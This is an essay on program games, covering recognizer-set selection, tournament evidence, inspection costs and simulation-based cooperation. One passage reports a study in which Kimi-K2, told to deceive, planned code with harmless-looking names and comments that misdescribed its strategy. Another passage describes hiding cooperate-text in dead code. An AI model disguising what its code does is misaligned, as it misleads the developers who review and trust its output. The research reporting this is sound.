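Covering every design is not always best. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) defines a set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner and would stop doing so if any policy were removed. Among the recognizers, X with Z and X with Y both meet the equivalent definition for designs. But this criterion ignores how common each design is and what is lost by covering it. If the probability of design 3 fell from 0.10 to 0.02, adding Z would gain 0.04 and lose 0.05, so the best set would be X alone.

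### When a greedy choice is good enough

A simple way to build a set is to start with nothing and repeatedly add whichever recognizer increases the value most. This greedy method adds X, then Z, and stops because Y would reduce the value. It finds the best set in this example but can miss it in others.

When there are no costs, a developer may want the largest benefit from at most K recognizers. If an empty set has no benefit, adding a recognizer never reduces the benefit, and returns diminish, then the greedy set achieves at least 1 − ((K − 1)/K)^K of the best possible benefit. This guarantee is 75% for two recognizers and falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as K grows.

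Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) proved in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* that no algorithm with the same order of computation can guarantee more. They also gave a method that uses extra computation to raise the guarantee, by trying every starting group of a given size and filling the remaining places greedily. With three places, the guarantee is about 70% for the plain greedy method, 83% when starting with each recognizer in turn, and 100% when starting with each pair.

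The guarantee applies only to the benefit, so subtracting costs weakens it. Suppose the best set has a benefit of 1.00 and a cost of 0.70, for a net value of 0.30. A set with 63% of that benefit and the same cost would have a net value of −0.07. Net value can also fall as the set grows, which violates one of the guarantee's conditions.

*Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (Harshaw, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the greedy method can then fail by starting with a high-cost item that has the highest net value, after which no other item is worth its cost. Suppose there are four designs, each with probability 0.10. One recognizer accepts all four and costs 0.50, for a net value of 0.30. Four others each accept a single design and cost 0.02, for a net value of 0.18 each. The greedy method takes the broad recognizer and stops, because the narrow ones would now add only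 costs, even though the four narrow recognizers together would have had a net value of 0.72.

Harshaw and colleagues correct this by giving benefits less weight at first and raising the weight at each step. With room for four recognizers, their method counts only about 42% of each benefit at the first step. The broad recognizer then scores 0.34 − 0.50 = −0.16, while a narrow one scores 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. The method picks a narrow recognizer at all four steps, for a total net value of 0.72.

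In general, their method guarantees about 63% of the best set's benefit minus all of that set's cost. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee more in a reasonable amount of time if it can learn about benefits only by evaluating sets one at a time. This guarantee can be very weak. Chen and Kuhnle (2026) point out in *Curvature Beyond Positivity* that it is empty once the best set's cost reaches about 63% of its benefit. If the cost were half of the benefit, as in the earlier example with a gain of 0.09, the method would be guaranteed to achieve only about 26% of the best net value. With p at 0.07, the cost would be 71% of the benefit and the guarantee would be empty, although the recognizer would still gain 0.036.

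Chen and Kuhnle propose a greedy method that also removes any recognizer that later additions have made worthless. Its guarantee depends on curvature, a measure of how much the value of some items shrinks when others are present. In the example with four designs, removal doesn't help because the method stops after adding the broad recognizer. The guarantee in that case is about 35% of the best net value, and the method achieves 42%.

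Developers can often avoid these problems by evaluating every possible set of recognizers. Five recognizers form 32 sets, ten form 1,024 and twenty form about a million, which an ordinary computer can check quickly. Forty form about a trillion, so approximate methods become useful, but a developer would rarely have forty well-understood schemes to choose from.

Checking every set also works when recognizers share a component. Suppose two recognizers each raise expected value by 0.06, but both need the same proof searcher, which lowers it by 0.10. Adding either one alone loses 0.04, so the greedy method would add neither, even though adding both gains 0.02. Returns no longer diminish, because each recognizer is worth more when the other is present.

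### What the calculation holds fixed

The most important assumption is that counterparts' designs stay the same whatever the developer chooses. But other developers may adopt a scheme, or write mimics of it, because more agents accept it, and p and q would then depend on the developer's decision. The calculation is most reliable when the agent is too minor for other developers to notice, or when the period is too short for them to respond.

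An expected value calculation also treats a one in a thousand chance of losing 50 units as equivalent to a certain loss of 0.05. Over 1,000 encounters, the recognizer in the example gains 90 units on average, but the chance of at least one compromise is about 63%. A developer who could not tolerate a single loss of that size should give it more weight than the expected value does.

Finally, the formula assumes that the added code doesn't affect counterparts that the recognizer isn't meant for. This assumption can fail even if nobody rewrites a program. Suppose the agent is currently a CwC program and 8% of counterparts are exact copies of it. Adding any recognizer changes the agent's text, so those counterparts begin to defect. The developer loses 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 per encounter, which turns the gain of 0.09 into a loss of 0.07.

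A similar assumption appears in the closest published model of the decision, from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024). Players assign probabilities to the programs they might face and submit the program with the highest expected payoff. A player can extend a program so that it renegotiates. The extended program computes the outcome the original programs would produce. If that outcome is inefficient and the counterpart proposes the same improvement, both programs adopt it. Otherwise, the extended program acts as the original would have.

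DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players never lose by adding renegotiation if they are certain that counterparts won't punish it. This condition means that a counterpart that doesn't renegotiate responds to the extended program as it would to the original. Payoffs in their model depend only on the actions played, so the extra code doesn't itself lower them. Under the same conditions, and without mimics or exploitable cooperators, the recognizer formula reduces to (R − P)·p·h, which is never negative. CwC violates the no-punishment condition.

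They also give an example where accepting more outcomes can leave an agent worse off. Two people's AI assistants must agree on a meeting time, and each person prefers a different slot. One assistant expands the set of outcomes it will accept to include a compromise worth 1 to each person. This helps against a counterpart with which it would otherwise have got less. Against another counterpart, the rule for choosing among mutually acceptable outcomes may select the compromise over one that the assistant's owner would have preferred. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve this by letting the assistant offer the compromise only to the first counterpart. A recognizer already makes the agent's cooperation selective in this way, but every counterpart can still read the recognizer's code.

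## Estimating which designs counterparts will use

In the worked example, the recognizer is worth adding if at least 5% of counterparts use the new scheme. A developer who has not yet met those counterparts has to estimate that share from other evidence, along with the shares of mimics and unconditional cooperators. Little evidence exists. Hobbyists have held a few tournaments between programs that read each other's code, and in one recent study, language models wrote such programs. Nobody appears to have counted the designs of deployed agents.

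### What the prior has to cover

A list of published schemes leaves out many of the programs that an agent could meet. The prior needs room for at least these kinds:

| Kind of counterpart | What it does | Where it enters the gain formula |
|---|---|---|
| Known scheme that the agent doesn't yet cooperate with | Cooperates with programs that pass its test | p |
| Mimic | Passes the recognizer's test, then defects | q |
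| Unconditional cooperator | Cooperates with everyone | u, if the agent would have exploited it |
| Broken program | Crashes, never halts, or does something its author didn't intend | Depends on what it ends up doing |
| Unlisted design | Unknown | Nowhere, until the developer identifies it |

If a program that never halts counts as defecting, many broken programs are in effect DefectBots, and an agent loses nothing by defecting against them. But a bug can also turn a program into an unconditional cooperator. The prior should therefore reflect how programs behave, which may differ from what their authors intended. In a 2013 tournament, for example, one program was meant to copy whatever its counterpart would do, but it defected in every match. A developer who relied on the author's description would have counted it as a conditional cooperator.

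Some unlisted designs may not be code. *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* describes an experiment in which participants submit their strategies in ordinary language. A recognizer that compares program text or searches for proofs would be useless against such a counterpart.

### What hobbyists submitted

Alex Mennen organized the 2013 tournament, a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between 21 programs written in the language Scheme. Every program met every other program once, received its source code, and had ten seconds to answer. The prize for the highest total score was half a bitcoin. The top three programs, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored the other program's code and chose at random. The winner defected 80% of the time.

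Random choice did well partly because many other entries decided what to do by running their counterpart. A random program might cooperate in the trial run, leading the simulating program to cooperate, and then defect in the real match. The winners were also lucky. When someone reran the tournament 100 times, the official winner came third on average, and the programs that had finished second and third fell to seventh and sixth. The new leader cooperated only with unconditional cooperators. Against any other program, it waited nine seconds before defecting, so that a counterpart simulating it might run out of time.

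Three of the 21 entries (14%) always cooperated and four (19%) chose at random. At least three contestants described their programs as variants of one that runs its counterpart and copies the result. This is the idea behind the ε-grounded Fair Bot, which Oesterheld published five years later. Another contestant wrote a variation on PrudentBot, but it crashed whenever it simulated a counterpart that also ran other programs.

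Filan took part in a later tournament on Manifold, a website where users bet on the answers to questions. According to Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, entrants could submit up to three programs, each a line of JavaScript no longer than 240 characters. Each pair of programs played between 1 and 100 games, so programs could respond to earlier moves as well as to code.

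The organizer barred eight of the 62 submissions in advance, mostly because they modified variables outside their own code. Of the 54 programs that started, 12 (22%) failed during play, eight of them because of syntax errors. At least two of the remaining 42 (about 5%) cooperated unconditionally.

If all 42 programs had always cooperated, each would have scored 84 points, but the average was 59.5. An unconditional cooperator came last with 42, a DefectBot came 26th with 57, and tit for tat came tenth with 66. Only the winner, with 85, scored more than it would have under universal cooperation. It simulated its counterpart's current move, and the counterpart's next two moves if the winner defected twice. If the counterpart would cooperate now and then punish both defections, the winner played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected.

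The winner also had help from four programs that decided whether to cooperate based on their counterpart's ID number. Their authors had not arranged this with the winner. One author explained that he was more likely to profit by picking a promising program, helping it win and betting on it than by writing a winner himself. Filan said afterwards that he should have used his spare entries to cooperate with the program he was betting on and defect against the rest. No list of published schemes would have included this design, because it made sense only with the betting.

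Filan also recalled that many entrants' programs searched the counterpart's code for text that would, on its own, be an instruction to cooperate. A defecting program can include such text in a line that never runs. Oesterheld remembered similar checks from an earlier tournament and thought people learned little from them about the strategic problem.

Even the same organizer's next tournament would probably have attracted a different mix of programs. Manifold raised the limit to 300 characters and took submissions in several rounds, so entrants could write more complicated programs and create new ones between rounds.

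### What language models wrote

Developers increasingly have language models write their code, so the programs these models write may be a better guide than hobbyists' entries. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for two games, a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and earn a point for every coin they collect, but a player loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of their color.

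Two agents running Kimi-K2 each wrote ten programs per experiment. Before writing a new program, an agent received the other's previous program and the results so far. Each agent had one of three instructions: maximize your score, maximize it as cooperatively as possible, or maximize it and deceive the other player where that helps. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times and used GPT-4o to classify the programs.

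The agents' strategies clearly differed depending on their instructions. Agents with the cooperative instruction mostly wrote defenses against the other's previous program, and sometimes copied parts of it. Those with the deceptive instruction tried to exploit the other program most often, and were the only ones that regularly wrote code meant to mislead. The plain score maximizers mixed defense and exploitation. GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the programs written after the first round to have strategies unrelated to the other agent's previous program.

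In one Coin Game run, an agent with the deceptive instruction planned a program that would predict the other player's next move and choose the best reply. The agent also planned to use harmless-looking function names and comments that described the program as a simple greedy rule. A developer who estimates the prior from comments or documentation would misclassify this program.

The programs analyzed their counterpart's code much more in the first round than in later ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. This result may not carry over to one-shot encounters, because tit for tat responds to earlier moves, and an agent that meets each counterpart once can only respond to its code.

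Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate how a mixed population would change if the types that earned more than average became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score maximizers took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the starting mix determined which one emerged. A developer who knew that its counterparts' developers all used Kimi-K2 would therefore also need to know what instructions the model received and which type was common at the start to predict whether it would face cooperators or deceivers.

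A smaller experiment suggests that programs by the same model might be compatible without any agreement. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had DeepSeek-V3 separately write programs that cooperate with similar programs, judging similarity from the text. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves. After rounds where both had cooperated, they cooperated on 305 of 306 moves. However, the researchers also suggested in the prompt that programs cooperate at first and fall back on tit for tat when the text was inconclusive. Two programs that followed this advice would cooperate even if their similarity tests were always inconclusive.

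### How closely these samples resemble deployed agents

| | 2013 tournament | 240-character tournament | Programs by Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games per match** | 1 | 1 to 100 | 10 |
| **Author** | Volunteers | Volunteers | One language model |
| **Main limit** | Ten seconds to answer | 240 characters, one second to answer | No imports, short model responses |
| **Incentive** | Prize for the highest total | Betting profits | An instruction to maximize the score |

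The 2013 tournament is the only one of the three with the one-shot game that this analysis assumes, but it is also the oldest and the smallest. Its prize went to the highest total, which gave contestants a reason to gamble and to lower their rivals' scores. A developer who cares about an agent's average payoff has no reason to do either. Deployed agents should also fail less often than tournament entries, since companies usually test software before releasing it and testing would reveal a syntax error. Subtler mistakes, such as the one that made an entry always defect when it was meant to cooperate conditionally, could easily survive testing.

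None of the samples gives a usable estimate of the share of counterparts that will use DUPOC or CIMCIC. A general proof searcher would hardly fit in 240 characters, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not sort their programs by scheme. The tournaments do show that a prior that put all its weight on working, published schemes would have been badly wrong about every recorded field. A developer has to estimate the share of any particular scheme mostly from knowledge of who is building agents and what tools they use.

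### Whether to exploit unconditional cooperators

Unconditional cooperators made up a noticeable share of both tournaments, and an agent earns one more unit against each of them by defecting. The ε-grounded Fair Bot forgoes this extra unit, and Oesterheld and Filan disagreed in their February 2026 interview about how much that matters.

Filan considered it a real defect. Most things an agent meets are not strategic, he argued, and a water bottle doesn't deserve cooperation just because it never does harm. People also submit careless programs to tournaments, perhaps because the stakes are low, and a good program should exploit them.

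Oesterheld replied that it depends on who wrote the counterpart. Someone who understands program games has little reason to submit a plain unconditional cooperator, so an author who does may have an ulterior motive. He described an author who chooses at random among several programs. The first cooperates with everyone. The second cooperates only if the counterpart would cooperate with the first, the third only if the counterpart would cooperate with the second, and so on. An agent that meets the unconditional cooperator might then be inside a simulation that a stricter program is running to decide whether to cooperate with it. If the agent defects there, it loses the stricter program's cooperation in the real encounter.

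The disagreement comes down to two shares. Let w be the share of counterparts that cooperate unconditionally, and v the share that cooperate only with programs that don't exploit unconditional cooperators. By exploiting, an agent earns 4 instead of 3 from each unconditional cooperator, but 1 instead of 3 from each program that applies the test:

```
average gain from exploiting = (T − R)·w − (R − P)·v = w − 2v
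```

Exploiting scores higher on average than cooperating only if unconditional cooperators are more than twice as common as programs that punish exploitation. Against an author who submits each with probability one half, an exploiter averages 2.5 and a cooperator averages 3.

Oesterheld largely agreed with Filan about tournaments. His off-the-cuff guess was that about 30% of entries fundamentally don't work, for instance because they only check whether the counterpart's code contains some string. He thought very few entries would test for exploitation usefully. His 30% is compatible with the 22% of programs that failed during play on Manifold, because he was also counting programs that run but do nothing sensible. If even a third of his 30% were exploitable, w would be 0.10, and exploitation would be worthwhile unless v was above 0.05.

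The 2013 tournament gives each of them some support. One contestant submitted an unconditional cooperator partly because he didn't know Scheme well, which is the kind of entry Filan had in mind. But he had also simulated a tournament beforehand and found that unconditional cooperation did fairly well, and another contestant expected other programs to reward it. A third announced publicly that his program would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators, but he submitted one that defected against exactly those programs. The contestant whose program led the reruns said he had cooperated with unconditional cooperators to trick programs of this sort. So contestants did pay attention to how others treat unconditional cooperators, although at least one of them punished programs for cooperating with unconditional cooperators instead of for exploiting them.

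Oesterheld suggested that a program could take its counterpart's author into account if it knew who that was. It could be careful with code by someone who has published on program games, and exploit code by someone who has thought about the problem for ten minutes. Filan worried that such a check would make the program more complicated and harder for others to prove things about. Two developers might also write the check differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same situation. A developer with a fixed support set can use the idea more simply by estimating w and v separately for each group of likely counterparts before release.

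A developer who wants to exploit unconditional cooperators has to identify them first. In a repeated game, a program can defect once and see whether the counterpart retaliates, but it can't do this in a one-shot game. PrudentBot checks how the counterpart treats DefectBot, an imperfect test because a counterpart might cooperate with DefectBot and still punish PrudentBot. Filan proposed looking for a proof that the counterpart would cooperate even if the program defected. Oesterheld thought this might work, but expected the same obstacle that PrudentBot needs PA+1 to overcome. When two such programs meet, each might be unable to prove that the other's search for a reason to defect will fail.

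### Deciding with a prior that the developer doesn't trust

Suppose the developer of the agent in the worked example believes only that p lies between 0 and 0.20. A developer who prepares only for the worst case, p = 0, ignores the cooperation the agent would miss if p were high.

Minimax regret does. The regret of a choice is the difference between what it earns and what the better choice would have earned, given the true value of p. The developer finds the largest possible regret for each choice and takes the choice where it is smallest. The gain from the recognizer is 1.8p − 0.09, which gives these regrets:

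| Choice | Regret if p = 0 | Regret if p = 0.05 | Regret if p = 0.20 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the scheme | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Leave it out | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The developer should support the scheme, because the largest possible regret from supporting it is a third of the largest possible regret from leaving it out. A developer who runs many agents could reduce the largest average regret further, to about 0.07, by including the recognizer in three quarters of them.

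The method doesn't require a developer to choose a probability, but its result still depends on the range, and a carelessly chosen upper limit can decide it. Because the gain rises linearly with p, supporting the scheme has the smaller maximum regret whenever the midpoint of the range is above the break-even value of 0.05. With a range from 0 to 0.08, the largest regrets would be 0.09 for supporting the scheme and 0.054 for leaving it out, so the better choice by this method would change to leaving it out.

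Uncertainty about other inputs matters too. If the chance of a compromise, a, could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.01, including the recognizer could lose as much as 0.54 per encounter, when p is 0 and a is 0.01. The largest regret for leaving the recognizer out is still 0.27, which is smaller, so the developer should leave it out.

### Learning the prior from encounters

An agent in a program game receives its counterpart's code, so it can save a copy even when it defects. The developer can later study the copies and count how many counterparts used a given scheme. Unlike a player in an ordinary repeated game, the agent doesn't have to risk cooperating to learn about its counterpart.

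Suppose the developer starts with a uniform prior, meaning that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n encounters with k sightings of the scheme, the average of the updated distribution is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the log contains no sightings in 60 encounters, the average falls from 1/2 to 1/62, or about 0.016. The table shows how the result depends on the number of sightings:

| Sightings in 60 encounters | Estimated p | Expected gain from the recognizer |
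|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | −0.061 |
| 1 | 0.032 | −0.032 |
| 2 | 0.048 | −0.003 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.084 |

The developer should add the recognizer after three sightings but not after two. Even with no sightings, there is about a 4% chance that p is above 0.05, so a developer who can easily update the agent should keep logging.

If p is really 0.10, an agent that waits 60 encounters before getting the recognizer forgoes 60 × 0.09 = 5.4 units. If p is really 0, an agent that has the recognizer from the start loses the same amount over those encounters. A developer who can update the agent later may therefore have no strong reason to prefer starting with or without the recognizer, but one who can't update it gets no benefit from logging.

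These calculations treat every encounter as independent evidence, which is often wrong. If the 60 counterparts came from only six developers, and each developer's agents shared one design, the log would provide closer to six independent observations than 60. With no sightings in six observations, the estimate is 1/8, or 0.125, and supporting the scheme still looks worthwhile. The agent's developer should therefore record each counterpart's author, where possible, as well as its code.

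Someone also has to classify the programs correctly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could read the code of 239 human-written strategies and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and models generally did worse on programs that made random choices. Newer models may well be more accurate, but even a modest error rate distorts the count of a rare design. If 5% of counterparts used a scheme, and a classifier misjudged about 12% of the programs that used it and 12% of those that didn't, it would report the scheme in about 16% of counterparts. The developer would then estimate p at about three times its true value, and so should check the reported cases by hand.

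A developer can also use a log to estimate the chance that the next counterpart will have a design the developer has never seen. A method by I. J. Good and Alan Turing divides the number of designs that have appeared exactly once by the number of encounters. If six designs have each appeared once in 60 encounters, the estimated chance is one in ten.

Old entries become less informative as developers release new programs. The developer can give them less weight, for example by halving an entry's weight after every 100 further encounters. The log's total weight then never exceeds that of about 145 new entries, so the estimate follows changes in the population but never becomes very precise.

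## The cost of inspecting a counterpart

In the worked example, the agent lost 0.03 per encounter to inspection, whatever test it ran and whichever counterpart it met. In practice, the cost varies enormously. Comparing two texts takes a fraction of a second, while a proof search can run past any deadline. The order of the tests also matters because it determines how often the agent has to run the slow ones.

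### What each test consumes

Comparing the counterpart's text with a stored text takes at most one pass and can end at the first character that differs. It takes so little computation because the developer studied the stored program before release and decided that it was safe to cooperate with.

A proof search does that work during the encounter. Critch limits the length of proofs in characters instead of lines, since a three-line proof could contain a line too long for any computer to store. The crudest search tries every string within the limit. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^17 strings of ten characters, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about three years to try them. Theorem provers do far better by building proofs from rules, but the number of possible proofs still grows exponentially with their length. A search can stop once it finds a proof,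 so it takes longest when no proof exists within the limit. DUPOC therefore searches up to its limit against DefectBot, although it would have defected without searching.

Simulating a counterpart takes as much computation as running it. The ε-grounded Fair Bot finishes almost immediately against DefectBot, but against DUPOC it usually has to run DUPOC's entire proof search. The advantage is that the agent doesn't need to understand the counterpart's code. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

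When two ε-grounded Fair Bots meet, the first call leads to (1 − ε)/ε nested calls on average, or 99 when ε is 0.01. At that value of ε, an agent with time for only 299 nested calls would miss its deadline in about 5% of encounters, because those reach 300 or more.

A larger ε shortens the chain of nested calls but lets defectors gain more. The next table covers the case where both programs use the same ε and each nested call carries a penalty of 0.0001 units.

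| ε | Average nested calls with a copy | Cost of those calls | Average loss to a DefectBot | Total for one copy and one DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.0999 | 0.001 | 0.1009 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.0009 | 0.1 | 0.1009 |

If the agent meets *n* copies for every DefectBot and each call costs *k*, the total cost is lowest when ε is about √(nk). With equal numbers of each and *k* = 0.0001, that is about 0.01.

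### Skipping the chain

In his interview with Oesterheld, Filan objected that these calls are wasteful, since two DUPOCs need only the time it takes to find one proof. Oesterheld largely agreed and suggested that an agent could check whether the counterpart is a known ε-grounded program and, if so, work out the result without running it.

The agent would first draw the length of the chain at random. If U is a random number between 0 and 1, then ln(U)/ln(1 − ε), rounded down, has the same distribution as the number of nested calls. When U is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, for instance, the chain has 68. The agent would then take the action of the program that ends the chain and apply each earlier program's response to it. Two ε-grounded Fair Bots cooperate whatever the length, so against one of them the agent can skip even the random draw:

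```
FastFairBot(q):
  if q is the text of a known ε-grounded Fair Bot: return C
  with probability ε: return C
  otherwise: return q(FastFairBot)
```

The known program benefits as well. When it runs FastFairBot, it gets an answer after one nested call instead of an average of 99.

As Filan noted, an extra space in the counterpart's code would make this comparison fail. Unlike in CwC, the mismatch only causes a delay, because FastFairBot then simulates the counterpart and both programs still cooperate. Text comparison is much safer as a shortcut backed by a more robust test than as the only test.

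### Simulating several programs at once

Some agents need more than one simulation per call. In a game with three players, an agent may simulate both of the others. Even with two players, some strategies for repeated games depend on the agent's own last move as well as its counterpart's, so a program that imitates them has to simulate both players.

If each call starts two simulations with probability 1 − ε, there are 2(1 − ε) simulations on average at the first level, 4(1 − ε)² at the second, and so on. With ε at 0.01, the average is about 930 at the tenth level and 860,000 at the twentieth. Cooper and colleagues show that the average running time is infinite whenever ε is at most one half, and that below one half the programs may never finish. Let H be the probability that a call finishes. It does so if it answers at once or if both of its simulations finish:

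```
H = ε + (1 − ε)·H²
```

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and Cooper and colleagues prove that H can't exceed the smaller one. With ε at 0.01, about 99% of encounters would never end. Raising ε above one half would solve this, but the programs would then mostly act without inspecting each other.

Cooper and colleagues propose making all the simulations stop at the same level. Every program receives the same list of random numbers. If the first number is below ε, the program answers at once. Otherwise it removes that number and passes the rest of the list to every program it simulates. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The original call and the first level of simulations both continue, and every simulation at the second level stops.

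This guarantees only that the programs eventually finish. The number of calls still doubles at each level, so the average running time remains infinite for small ε. But most of these calls are duplicates, because every simulation of the same program at the same level receives the same list. If the agent stores and reuses each result, three programs with ε at 0.01 need only about 3 × 99 = 297 different simulations on average.

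Without a shared list, each program can pass its own random numbers to its simulations, and the programs still finish. But the agent then predicts its counterparts' actions using different random numbers from the ones they will use, and the programs can't sustain every cooperative outcome that shared randomness allows. A developer whose agent only plays the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma can avoid these problems by simulating only the counterpart, once per call.

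### Which test to run first

An agent with several recognizers can stop as soon as one of them accepts the counterpart. Suppose each counterpart follows at most one scheme and the recognizers make no mistakes. Recognizer A costs 0.04 to run and accepts a scheme that half of all counterparts use. Recognizer B costs 0.002 and accepts a scheme that only 10% use.

```
A first: 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.041
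B first: 0.002 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.038
```

B should go first, although A is five times as likely to succeed. Running the tests from the highest ratio of probability to cost to the lowest minimizes the average total cost. Here the ratios are 0.5/0.04 = 12.5 for A and 0.1/0.002 = 50 for B. To see why this works, consider any two neighboring tests, *i* and *j*. Running *i* first saves p_i·c_j on average, because *j* is unnecessary whenever *i* succeeds. Running *j* first saves p_j·c_i. So *i* should go first if p_i/c_i is greater than p_j/c_j, and swapping any neighboring pair that is in the wrong order lowers the average total.

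A proof search costs less when it succeeds than when it fails, and for such tests the ratio should use the cost of failure. The agent runs the successful test in either order, so the order changes the total cost only by changing which failed tests the agent runs. If A cost 0.01 when it succeeded and 0.04 when it failed, the totals would fall to 0.026 with A first and 0.023 with B first, but putting B first would still save 0.003.

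The rule can fail when one counterpart passes more than one test. An important case is a text comparison that recognizes some of the programs a later proof search would accept anyway. The comparison adds no cooperation, but it saves the cost of the search whenever the text matches. If comparing costs 0.002 and searching costs 0.04, the comparison is worthwhile when more than 0.002/0.04 = 5% of counterparts match. The same calculation applies to FastFairBot's first line, with the cost of the nested calls in place of the proof search.

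### When to stop testing

Each failed test makes the remaining schemes more likely. Suppose the agent from the last example also has recognizer C, which costs 0.03 to run and detects a scheme that 0.8% of counterparts use. If the agent ran C in every encounter, its expected gain would be 2 × 0.008 = 0.016, which is less than the cost. But if the agent runs C only after A and B fail, 60% of counterparts have already been ruled out, and C's scheme accounts for 0.008/0.4 = 2% of the rest. The expected gain is then 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, which exceeds the cost.

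A developer who runs the tests in sequence should therefore multiply each test's cost in the gain formula by the share of encounters that reach that test. For C, the gain is then 0.016 − 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.004 per encounter.

A simple stopping rule is to run the next test only if its expected gain exceeds its cost. This rule sometimes stops too early, because it ignores what the agent would learn from a failure. If two schemes each had a probability of 40% and each test cost 0.85, either test alone would lose 0.05 on average. But if the first test failed, the other scheme's probability would rise to two thirds, and running the second test would gain 0.48 on average. A plan to run the second test only if the first failed would gain 0.24 on average. When costs are a large fraction of the payoffs, a developer should therefore compare whole sequences of tests.

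The agent can also stop testing early if it finds a reason to defect. Oesterheld suggested checking whether the counterpart ever reads the other program's code. If it doesn't, it can't reward cooperation, so defecting earns more whether the counterpart is DefectBot or an unconditional cooperator. This quick check could spare the agent a long proof search that was bound to fail, but it would also lose any cooperation that depends on not exploiting unconditional cooperators.

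### When inspection is optional

An agent can also reduce the cost of inspection by inspecting only some counterparts. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer apply their model of paid simulation to a trust game.

Alice has $100,000 in savings and can hire an AI assistant from the company Bobble to manage them. If the assistant cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice can't check what the assistant will do, so she expects Bobble to defect and declines. Bobble then shares enough code for Alice to simulate the assistant at a cost of $7,000, and she trusts it only if the simulation shows it will cooperate.

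Alice can't simply simulate every time. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, the simulations would never tell her anything new, and she could save $7,000 by trusting the assistant blindly. But if she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium where they do business, both therefore randomize (amounts in thousands of dollars):

- Let *t* be the chance that Alice trusts blindly. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating and 150t by defecting. These are equal when t is 1/6, so Alice simulates five times out of six.
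- Let *d* be the chance that Bobble defects. Simulating costs Alice 7 and saves her an average of 100d. These are equal when d is 7%.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, whereas both would gain nothing if Alice declined. But the equilibrium where Alice declines without simulating still exists, so making inspection available doesn't guarantee cooperation.

Whenever the simulating player inspects only some of the time in equilibrium, the information is worth exactly what it costs. Cheaper simulation doesn't lead Alice to simulate more often, because her rate depends on Bobble's payoffs. If the cost fell to $1,000, she would still simulate five times out of six, but Bobble would defect only 1% of the time and her average gain would rise to $23,750.

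In a program game, by contrast, the counterpart's developer may be able to read the agent's inspection rule before writing a program. If Alice could publicly commit to simulating slightly more than five times out of six, Bobble would do best to cooperate every time, and she would gain about $19,170. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector would earn 4 − 3*x* on average against an agent that inspected a fraction *x* of its counterparts and cooperated with the rest. This is less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating if *x* is more than one third.

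This deters only developers who respond to incentives, so it has no effect on a program that defects because of a bug or one released before the agent existed. Skipping an inspection saves *c* but loses one unit if the counterpart defects. With *c* at 0.03, skipping is worthwhile only if fewer than 3% of the uninspected counterparts defect, which seems optimistic given how many tournament entries were broken.

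Kovařík and his coauthors prove that when lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, sufficiently cheap simulation allows an equilibrium that is better for both players. In other games, cheap simulation can harm both. In one example, two people would start a profitable company together if neither could simulate the other, and one of them would then choose a password to protect their share of the money. If the other could cheaply simulate that choice, they could learn the password and steal the money, so the first person would refuse to join.

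### When the counterpart controls access to its code

The password example shows why a counterpart might not let the agent read its code. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies players who decide who sees their private information. In its main example, two countries are close to war over territory, and one doesn't know how strong the other's army is. The other could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defenses, which its rival could then attack. So it refuses, and if its rival thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, the two go to war even when the army is strong.

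Players can solve this through conditional disclosure, in which each player commits to revealing its information only to players who have made the same commitment, and to punishing anyone else without revealing anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it.

Each player's disclosure depends on the other's, which risks an endless regress, as with the ε-grounded Fair Bot. The program avoids this by disclosing unconditionally with a small probability ε, using a shared random signal so that all copies do so together. This makes the program slightly exploitable. Another player can gain at most (1 − ε)^−2 − 1 times the highest payoff in the game by deviating, which is about 0.08 when ε is 0.01 and the highest payoff is 4.

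Reading a program's source code to learn how it decides may also reveal its owner's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for the strategy separate from the code that holds private information. This would also make inspection less work, since counterparts would have less code to read. They also suggest that the agents place copies of themselves in a secure container, where the copies read each other's full code and report only the resulting actions and permitted disclosures. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the container deletes its contents.

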